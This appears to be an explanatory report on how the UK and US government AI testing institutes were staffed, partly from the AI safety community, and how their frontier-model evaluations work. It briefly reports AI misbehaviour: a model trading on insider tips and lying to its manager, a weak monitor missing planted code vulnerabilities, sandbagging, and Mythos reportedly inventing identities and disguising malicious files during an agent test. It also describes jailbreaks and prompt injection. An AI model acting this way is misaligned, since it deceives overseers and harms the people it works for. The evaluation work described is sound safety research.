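# The AI safety community as a source of staff for government AI testing

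## What does testing a frontier AI model take, and who counts as the safety community?

Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies that test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) for abilities that could cause serious harm. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, both called the AI Safety Institute, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government institutions that work on the safety of advanced AI, focus on evaluations and have no regulatory powers. The UK body was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and is still abbreviated as AISI. The US body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It became the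 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Some of the best-known technical staff at these institutes came from a small research community that worries about catastrophic risk from AI. Part of that community's money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good. Judging how much governments depended on this community is hard without knowing what testing AI models involves and who counts as a member.

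### One evaluation from start to finish

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the test results for that model, which the developer Anthropic announced in April 2026.

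Long before they have a model to test, evaluators choose a threat and trace the path from a model's abilities to real damage, a step they call risk modelling. For cyberattacks, according to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, staff work with partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, to identify scenarios in which AI could cause significant harm. AISI then defines what a model would have to be able to do in each. For loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and cannot readily be stopped, AISI borrows fault tree analysis from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Risk modelling therefore requires knowledge of attackers and of how systems fail. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information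 about threat actors. This gives a government an advantage over a university or a charity.

Many of the tasks in cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A computer can mark them, but each covers only a narrow skill. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the institute's move from public puzzles of this kind to custom "ranges", which are whole simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to the takeover of the network. Building a range takes people who break into networks for a living, and AISI went outside government for some of them. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the security firm SpecterOps, quotes the institute thanking the firm for helping to design and build the ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks. AISI's *AI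 Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) records that experts at another firm, Trail of Bits, broke cyberattacks down into discrete tasks for the institute in 2023. Biology tests likewise need biologists, who write the rubrics that a grader model applies to the answers.

Evaluators then need access to the model. Where no law compels access, testing before release (pre-deployment testing) requires the developer's consent. The kind of access matters as much as having it. AISI wants both the public version and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants the ability to switch safeguards off, permission to train the model further, and regular technical discussions with the company's own testers. In return, the institute has to keep secrets, so it gives each main company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name and restricts access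 to named lists of staff. This step requires information security, some diplomacy, and probably people whom a developer's engineers will treat as peers.

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs agent software, or "scaffolding", which passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and prompts the model to continue. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up for The Last Ones as a standard loop of reasoning and acting, with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The software also condenses the record of earlier steps so that a long attempt can continue. This kind of software engineering is new, and written guidance on it is thin and scattered. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, excluded evaluations of agents from its best practices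 and referred readers to other works for topics such as scaffolding design. The works it recommended included a NIST document and a protocol by METR, a non-profit from the safety community.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It is where testers can most easily go wrong without noticing, because a weak model and a poor set-up can produce the same low score. Staff rewrite prompts, add tools, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls this work "part science, part craft" and cites research in which such techniques raised performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Results also depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each attempt can use. The limit for The Last Ones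 was 100 million per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point. Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the tasks they later score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. Above all, elicitation takes practice with frontier models, because there was no settled method to learn from a book. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guideline in 2026, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

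The evaluators group the 32 steps into nine milestones to score partial progress. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These figures mean little without a human baseline. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a person about 20 hours. Measuring a baseline takes more work than estimating one, because someone has to recruit people with the right level of expertise, decide how long they get and whether they may use the internet, and give them a reason to try. Experimental psychologists and statisticians know this kind of problem well.

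AISI drafts much of its report before the model arrives, because the testing window may be short. Staff write down the methods, the baselines and the form of the headline claims, and reviewers approve them. In AISI's plan, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Full red-teaming, in which experts probe the model by hand, and studies with human participants can take several weeks. Staff must also judge what a result cannot support. AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Some findings are too sensitive to publish. AISI also says that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

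No single profession covers all of this. Intelligence agencies and security firms knew about attackers, and plenty of scientists can design an experiment. Agent software and elicitation were much newer everywhere, and the safety community had produced some work in those areas by 2023.

### Alignment organisations, effective altruism and the talent pipeline

An alignment organisation is one whose stated purpose is to make advanced AI follow human intentions or to reduce catastrophic risk from it. Three of them supplied demonstrations for the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where the UK launched AISI, which later summarised the results. METR, formerly ARC Evals, showed an agent that planned a phishing attack on a student volunteer. The agent researched him accurately and drafted the email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Apollo Research put a model in charge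 of a fictional company's share portfolio and found that it traded on an insider tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager afterwards. Redwood Research had a weaker model check code written by a stronger one, and the checker missed deliberately planted vulnerabilities about half the time. AISI presented these as demonstrations for a broad audience, not as robust evaluations, but METR's is recognisably an early version of the agent tests described above.

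Effective altruism partly overlaps with this group. Only part of the movement prioritizes catastrophic risk from AI, and people can work on alignment without belonging to the movement. Its money matters more than its membership for staffing institutes, because donors linked to it fund many of the courses, fellowships, grants and job boards that lead people into AI safety work.

MATS, a research fellowship that has run since late 2021, is a good example. Fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London on a project supervised by an established researcher in alignment, governance or security. They receive $1,250 a week for expenses, housing or a housing stipend, $2,000 of computing a week, and a research manager who helps scope the project and clear obstacles. They can then apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research, which more than 80% of fellows get. The programme's stated aim is to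 reduce the risks from unaligned AI by relieving a shortage of talent in the field. Its alumni include Joseph Bloom, who heads model transparency at AISI, and Jay Bailey, who used to work at AISI.

People also leave government testing for the safety community. Tom Reed worked mostly on pre-deployment testing at AISI, moved to the AI policy think tank GovAI, and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism.

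### Three ways to count a recruit

A "safety-community recruit" is a staff member with a documented tie to the AI safety community, and the number of recruits depends on which ties count. The narrow definition includes only people who had worked at an alignment non-profit. A broader one adds people from AI companies' safety teams and academic alignment groups. The broadest also includes anyone the talent pipeline trained or funded.

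Geoffrey Irving joined AISI as a research director and became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says he previously led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He does not count as part of the safety community on the narrow definition. OpenAI began as a non-profit, but it set out to build general AI, so the term "alignment organisation" fits it poorly. On the broader definition, he is a very clear case. *Geoffrey Irving*, a biography on the website of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, adds a doctorate in computer science from Stanford, a spell at Google Brain, and work on computational physics and geometry at employers including the film studio Pixar. He therefore gained a good part of his technical skill outside the safety community, on either definition.

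The date of a tie also matters, and a tie should count only if it came before the government job. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* dates his move from DeepMind to December 2023 and his first day to April 2024, and announces that he is leaving to start a non-profit for alignment research. The non-profit is now called Resolution, and its founders include two members of AISI's alignment team. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation with roots in effective altruism, as its sole initial funder. Classifying Irving by his affiliations in late 2026 would put him in the narrow count and link him to effective altruist money, but the posts he held before AISI hired him would do neither.

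Bloom is a different kind of marginal case. On its own, his MATS fellowship puts him in only the broadest of the three counts.

### Comparable capacity and the counterfactual

Before asking whether governments could have managed without such people, one has to say what the alternative would have had to match. A large staff or a shelf of guidance documents would not be enough. A government has comparable testing capacity if it meets five conditions, each of which the existing institutes have met at least in part:

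1. It tests unreleased models. In 2024 the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1 during a limited period before release, using engineers, scientists and subject specialists from their own staff, and gave OpenAI the findings before the model came out, according to NIST.
2. It has its own test suites. AISI's research agenda mentions more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, apart from the ranges.
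3. It produces tools that others can reuse. AISI wrote Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, and in June 2026 AISI released further parts of the software behind its tests.
4. It publishes results. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) set out their methods and findings on o1 in biology, cyber, and software and AI development. AISI has also published trends across models, such as a rise in success on apprentice-level cyber tasks from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%.
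5. Developers act on what it finds. OpenAI credits its work with the two institutes with stronger safeguards against biological misuse and with fixes to security flaws in its products.

The last condition matters most and is the hardest to check, since the evidence comes largely from companies that have reason to look cooperative.

Judging how much the safety-community recruits contributed requires estimating what would have happened to this capacity if they had not been available. AISI's own studies of "human uplift" use the same reasoning. To learn what a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Observing that an attacker used the model would not be enough. Nobody can rerun the founding of an institute with a control group, so the closest available comparisons are with governments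 that recruited elsewhere, and with the standards bodies, national laboratories, agencies and universities that already had some of the skills in 2023.

A list of famous recruits shows who filled the posts, but not who would have filled them otherwise, how much later, or how well. It also favours researchers with a public reputation over the officials who worked with them. The government biography *Nate Burnikell* describes a civil servant who worked on the Covid-19 taskforce and the task force behind the Homes for Ukraine scheme, then led AISI's technical research and evaluation teams. A second, *Adam Beaumont*, gives the interim director's previous post as chief AI officer of GCHQ. Neither man fits the picture of an institute run by alignment researchers, but their careers do not show how easily AISI could have replaced the people who built the agents and elicited the models' capabilities.

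## Who built the UK's testing team, and how fast?

AISI began in June 2023 as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, published progress reports in the style of a start-up's investor updates, and these are the main source for the institute's first year. Each report also invited readers to apply for jobs, so its claims about the team need some care.

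### From one researcher to more than a hundred

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher who had worked on frontier AI. Writing for the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), he named the researcher as Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of such experience and had paused a doctorate in April to join the department. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the team claimed more than 50 years of experience between them. Its recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit focused on large-scale AI risks) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (a research group at Berkeley). Hogarth did not say how many came from each employer or how large the team was.

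He continued the count in a second report for the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that October. After the taskforce became AISI, he continued it in Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, and AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The newest figure is on AISI's *About* page, as of late November 2026.

| Date | Collective experience of frontier AI | Technical researchers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
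| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| September 2023 (week 11) | over 50 years | not given | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| October 2023 (week 18) | 150 years | not given | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| January to February 2024 | 168 years | 23 | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | not given | over 30 | AISI |
| November 2026 | not given | over 100 technical staff | AISI |

The size of the whole organisation is less clear. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, put it at roughly 100 employees. Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces that the foundation hired an AISI strategist, describes AISI's growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over the previous two years. The two accounts are compatible if the newspaper counted only technical staff.

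Hogarth called cumulative years of experience the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator. The total is a poor guide to what the team could do, because five senior scientists can have as many years between them as fifty recent graduates. The 23 researchers averaged about seven of the 168 years each, if the two figures cover the same people, but large language models of the kind the institute wanted to test had existed for only five or six. "Frontier" experience must therefore have included other machine learning research, but Hogarth never defined it. He credited Geoffrey Irving with eight years in machine learning, while Irving, writing later in 2024, claimed ten in AI and machine learning. It is also unclear whether a professor who kept his university job counted in full.

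The measure also leaves out most other skills that testing requires. A penetration tester or a virologist could bring decades of relevant knowledge and add nothing to the total AI experience. The measure undervalues young researchers too. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, was 25 when the New York Times interviewed him. His team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

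The team's combined experience grew quickly partly because it started so low. Hogarth claimed a tenfold increase in "state capacity" in 11 weeks based on a rise from 3 years to 50, but three or four senior hires could have produced much the same result. The total rose by only 18 years from November 2023 to January 2024, when he says the institute was consolidating its team, and by May he had stopped reporting it.

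### The scientists and researchers in charge

Yarin Gal, the first research director, joined in September 2023 from Oxford, where he led a machine learning group and remained an associate professor. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge whose group worked on deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research before the Bletchley summit. He left after six months to return to academia and AI safety advocacy.

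Two more leaders arrived in October. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work, and had written her doctoral thesis on AI governance. Rumman Chowdhury ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence. She had earlier led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics and a mass public attempt to break AI models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Chowdhury was to work on harms to society, but in February 2024 Hogarth announced that she and the institute would "find other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could continue her other projects. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford who had collaborated with DeepMind since its early days, joined to lead the work on societal impacts.

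Hogarth announced Irving's appointment in the same report. When Hogarth and Rajkumar were first hiring in July 2023, one candidate doubted they would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Judging by his own account, Irving joined because he thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that technical work close to policy was especially short of senior people. He also disliked the thought that safety work inside a company might speed up AI progress. Nearly everyone he consulted advised him to take the job.

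Irving joined the institute in April 2024, two months after Hogarth reported that pre-deployment testing had begun, so he did not build the first tests. By his own description, most of the technical work he found there consisted of evaluations, but he spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. He also advised on evaluations and probably made the institute more attractive to other researchers.

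Most of these leaders have since left. AISI listed Gal, Irving and Summerfield as research directors in March 2025, but by late 2026 its *Careers* page described Gal and Irving as former staff. Leung stayed longer and rose further, becoming chief technology officer in May 2024. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she split her week between AISI and Downing Street. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) states that she gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances.

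Of the six, only Summerfield still directs research. The other research director is now Pawan Mudigonda, who came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms. AISI has kept testing through an almost complete change of scientific leadership. This is some evidence that its ability to test no longer depends on particular people, though it doesn't show whether others could have started the work in 2023.

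### The civil servants and security officials

Hogarth wrote in September 2023 that building the civil service team had been as important as building the technical one. The taskforce called itself a start-up, but it had to follow the same rules as the rest of government. DSIT's most senior official was accountable for its spending, the Treasury's controls applied, and every appointment had to comply with the department's policy on conflicts of interest.

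Oliver Ilott became the taskforce's director after running the prime minister's domestic private office, and Hogarth thanked the prime minister for releasing him. Ilott had also led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team during the first year of the pandemic, and teams working on the Brexit negotiations and legislation. He was known in Whitehall for his ability to recruit. He ran AISI until 2025, when, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, DSIT promoted him to interim director general for AI.

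Nate Burnikell was also there from the beginning, as head of safety in the 2023 taskforce. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he entered the civil service through an internship for undergraduates from poorer backgrounds, followed by the Fast Stream, the government's graduate scheme. He set research strategy as deputy director of AISI's research unit. Officials therefore did more than handle contracts and payroll, since one of them had formal responsibility for strategy in an organisation whose research directors were well-known scientists.

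The links with the security services also date from the first months. The advisory board announced in September 2023 included two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It also included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. In 2025 Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ to serve as the institute's interim director. He had worked in government since 2007 and had run an AI research lab, and his biography, *Interim Director*, mentions crisis leadership during major terrorist incidents. He oversaw what AISI described as a period of rapid growth, then returned to GCHQ in August 2026.

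His successor is Henry de Zoete, whose background is in politics and business. Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) describes him as a former special adviser to Michael Gove at the Department for Education and former digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit. He later founded a company that went through the start-up programme Y Combinator. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he was Rishi Sunak's adviser on AI until July 2024 and in that role led the government's work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports that Burnikell became chief strategy officer when de Zoete became director.

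Rajkumar doesn't fit neatly into either group, because he was a machine learning researcher but worked as a policy adviser. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) calls him a leading figure behind the summit. He left the civil service in August 2024.

The officials' contribution is harder to document than the scientists', because civil servants do not publish papers on work such as getting exceptions to hiring rules. In May 2024 Hogarth left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome". But some of the rules that AISI eventually worked under are public, and they give an idea of what the officials had to arrange.

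### Pay, visas, computing power and money

The Frontier AI Taskforce said in its second report that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join. It could not match company salaries, so it appealed to them with its mission. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth learned that AI researchers had been urging their contacts to join, and that others had used up goodwill with company leaders to help the taskforce. He did not name anyone in either group. Recruiting through personal contacts is quick, but it tends to reach people the recommenders already know.

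AISI pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", according to its careers page. Staff receive the allowance in their normal pay and can spend it as they like, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary. Applicants for technical jobs take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise. AISI interviews applicants for non-technical jobs under civil service requirements, but does not make them answer in a rigid format.

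Nationality rules may have mattered as much as pay for hiring. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but its policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. Vetting varies by job, and some jobs need none. Security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level, developed vetting, usually requires ten. If the institute had required developed vetting for every job, it could not have hired most researchers from abroad, including the Americans it wanted to attract. In May 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to work more closely with the US government and partly to recruit there.

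In 2023 the taskforce also obtained computers through the data science team at 10 Downing Street, so that its researchers could fine-tune models and study their inner workings. It then supported the creation of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. AISI now claims priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity.

AISI's budget is £66 million per financial year. Larger published figures refer to different things. The New York Times put the government money behind the institute at £360 million. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, says AISI received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. At that rate £240 million would last a little over three and a half years, so it was probably a settlement for several years. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, as AFP reported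 in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) records the chancellor's confirmation. AFP did not give the period, so the money could nearly triple the budget if spent in one year or add less than half to it annually if spread over four.

All of this depended on political support at the top of government. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the prime minister himself announced that the leading companies would give the taskforce access to their models. That support outlasted both Sunak's government and DSIT, which was abolished in 2026. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is addressed to an AI minister who attends cabinet and serves in both the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department.

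### What the team delivered

By February 2024, its eighth month, AISI had begun to test models before release. Its 23 technical researchers worked with a network of partner organisations that had grown to more than 20, including security firms and safety non-profits. Hogarth did not say which models the institute had tested or what it had found, so his claim shows that AISI had access to models and had started testing, but not how good the tests were.

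AISI published better evidence in May, with results from an April exercise that tested models that were already public. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, defeated the safeguards. AISI released Inspect, its evaluation software, at the same time. It also reported that its agents had placed it among the top three teams on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. That result is narrow, but it is directly relevant to agent software, one of the newest skills in 2023. Within about 11 months, the institute had just over 30 technical researchers, its own tests, a tool that others could use and a competitive agent team.

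The institute did more work as its staff grew. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that it had tested more than 30 models since it began. Its researchers had also built a test for early signs that a model could copy itself, experimented with ways to detect "sandbagging" (a model hiding its abilities during a test), and published in *Science* a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. Inspect had gained companion tools for cyber tests and for research on controlling AI systems.

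In December 2025 AISI brought together two years of testing in its first Frontier AI Trends Report. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour had risen from below 5% to more than 40% in two years. One model had completed a cyber task that requires up to ten years of experience. Safeguards had also improved. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in one generation of models and several hours in the next.

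It is hard to say how much of that improvement AISI caused. According to Beaumont, its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards exposed dozens of vulnerabilities. Davies told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. But the companies also have their own security staff and reasons to stop jailbreaks.

The cyber findings were soon out of date. Four months after the Trends Report, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model in AISI's published tests to finish the simulated network attack described earlier. AISI, the only government body outside the US with access for safety testing, published its findings six days after the announcement. Another study that year, featured on AISI's home page, compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that recent open models performed about as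 well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*, an August 2026 news account, describes an agent test in which Mythos tried to install malicious software without specific instructions to do so. Mythos reportedly invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

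AISI's staff has become larger and more experienced, but the institute still needs each developer's consent to get access to a model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier.

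The institute's influence is easier to see inside government. On 30 November 2026 AISI published a letter from de Zoete and Burnikell to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that the institute was "highly uncertain" but believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham used the warning to argue for an agreement among the G20 countries, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* commits AISI to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

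## Who built the US testing team inside NIST?

The US institute started five months after the British taskforce, within a very different organization. The Commerce Department created it inside NIST in November 2023 to help carry out the department's duties under President Biden's executive order on AI. NIST already had scientists, procedures and a reputation for careful measurement. The institute had no director until February 2024, when Commerce appointed Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised the White House on economic policy. Elham Tabassi, a long-serving NIST scientist, became chief technology officer.

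### The leaders named in April 2024

Five more appointments followed in April. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes each person's duties and career. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and to contribute to guidance on testing and on reducing risks.

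Christiano counts as a safety-community recruit even under the narrow definition. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit for theoretical work on alignment, and launched the evaluation project that became METR. Before that, he led OpenAI's language model alignment team and did some of the first work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He joined the UK taskforce's advisory board in September 2023, about seven months before his US appointment.

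The other four came from elsewhere. Mara Quintero Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, had managed internal operations for 300 staff at the Economic Development Administration, another part of the Commerce Department. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was an anthropologist who headed an AI division at the University of Southern California. He had spent over a decade running programmes at DARPA and IARPA, which fund research for the military and the intelligence agencies. Rob Reich, a professor of political science on leave from Stanford, was to advise the institute and deal with civil society groups. Mark Latonero took charge of international work. He came from the White House science office and had earlier worked on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

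Only one of the seven leaders had come from an alignment organisation. That proportion is a poor measure of how far the institute depended on the safety community for testing, because Christiano was the only one of the five April appointees whose duties included running tests. Campbell's job, for example, did not require knowing how to elicit a model's abilities.

### The reported protest over Christiano

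News of Christiano's appointment had leaked the month before. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. According to the story, they feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, a view that prioritizes humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. The story traced the decision to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

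The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat cited "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", all anonymous. It did not say whether they worked at NIST, though a NIST scientist who talked to a reporter would have had good reason to hide that. It also did not say how many people had threatened to resign, and its wording would fit two as well as twenty. It mentioned no letter, and it published before hearing back from Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano.

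It is plausible that some NIST staff were uneasy, though the number is unclear. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research", and that a programme to test for hypothetical risks from general-purpose models was new. He understood why its scientists might be apprehensive. He also thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for the tasks in the executive order, which included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That is fair if it means testing what a model can do, but Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science, and judging whether a model's advice on pathogens would work takes a biologist.

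NIST had also already been criticised over procedure. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties faulted it for failing to announce a competitive process for research grants connected with the institute. Their main concern was a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. A secretive appointment three months later would have annoyed even people with no opinion about longtermism.

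Commerce went ahead with the appointment, and nobody is publicly known to have resigned over it. More than two years later, in July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still described Christiano as head of AI safety. He had stayed on after the change of president, though Kelly left soon after it, in February 2025. The Associated Press reported further departures in November 2026 but did not name who left, so it is unclear whether Christiano is still there.

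### The technical staff and their tests of American models

The US institute published nothing like Hogarth's progress reports, so the size of its technical team has to be inferred. Transformer puts AISI's staff at more than three times the US institute's. If AISI had roughly 100 employees, as the New York Times reported that spring, the US institute had at most about 33. If AISI had already grown into the hundreds, the US institute could have had twice that many. According to NIST, the institute's Applied Systems team works on the science of measuring AI. Transformer also reports that the institute is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

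The team became useful fairly quickly. Within about eight months of Christiano's appointment, it tested OpenAI's o1 with AISI before the model's release in 2024. But the Americans had an experienced partner in AISI, which had been testing models before release since at least February of that year.

The institute's access to American models has always depended on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration. In May 2026, Google, xAI and Microsoft signed deals to have their models tested before release, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

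Developers' own statements are the main evidence on what these tests achieved, and they are mixed. OpenAI has credited both institutes with improvements to its safeguards. Anthropic said in 2026 that the US institute's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP*, though a company has an interest in quoting praise of its own product. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the US institute. The US institute may have found problems that the companies did not publish, but on the public evidence AISI was the more productive tester of safeguards.

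### From safety institute to tester of Chinese models

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. Managers then told staff to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in AI systems, according to a Wired report cited in Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

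The tasks changed less than the rhetoric did. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* keeps voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It adds duties to assess foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors, and to track international competition. Christiano's original job description had also centred on national security, so most of his team's skills were still wanted.

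CAISI's first large study of this kind, in 2025, covered the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists the three DeepSeek models and four American ones that CAISI compared on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's models were also more expensive to use, and they were far easier to jailbreak or to hijack by planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

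An American agency invites suspicion when it finds American products better on almost every measure, and CAISI's later reports include some safeguards against bias. According to NIST, when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, staff committed to a set of benchmarks in advance so that they could not pick the ones with the most convenient results. They also used tests that DeepSeek's own report had left out, including a software engineering test whose tasks were not public. DeepSeek had presented the model as competitive with the American frontier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI's overall measure put it about eight months behind. But CAISI also published a finding that V4 cost less than other models of similar capability, the reverse of its finding on cost in the 2025 study, and this suggests that the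 agency was not only trying to make Chinese models look bad.

NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* complains that CAISI has revealed little about how it evaluates language models. The complaint is harsh on CAISI's published reports, but fairer for its work on American models, far less of which is public. CAISI's 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is careful about what the tests can support. CAISI found that the model seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get round its safeguards.

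### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. He had done alignment research at OpenAI and most recently worked at Anthropic, so he counts as a safety-community recruit under the broader definition. He lasted four days in the job. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

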